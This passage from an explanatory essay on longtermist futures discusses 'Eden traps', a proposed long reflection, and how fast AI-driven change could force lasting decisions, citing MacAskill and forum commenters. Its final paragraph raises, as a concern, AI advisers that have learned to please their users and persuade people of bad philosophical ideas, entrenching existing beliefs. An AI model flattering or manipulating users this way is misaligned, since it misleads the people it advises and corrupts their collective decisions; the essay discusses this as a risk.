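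Eden traps require lock-in, so a long reflection that kept the future open would prevent all of them for as long as it lasted. People could try living in a happy world without growth and leave if they came to regret it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* argued that questions about the best future can wait, because if well-intentioned people control the first very powerful AI, they will hold a long reflection and get the answers then. MacAskill replied that he thinks the questions matter now, though he is unsure how much progress anyone can make on them.

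There may not be time to wait. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in less than ten years, and that some hard-to-reverse decisions will come before anyone has an aligned superintelligence to advise them. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Decisions about who owns other star systems or what rights digital minds have could come just as quickly, and the first people to make them might settle them permanently.

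A long reflection would also need some authority strong enough to stop anyone from seizing the future early, and that authority might refuse to give up its power. Even if nobody seized control, the debate could go wrong because people would probably rely on AI advisers. A commenter in the Moorhouse discussion thread warned that AI might become better at persuading people of bad philosophical ideas than at making progress in philosophy. If the advisers had learned to please their users, people might spend a thousand years becoming more confident in what they already believed, and then vote to enter an Eden trap.
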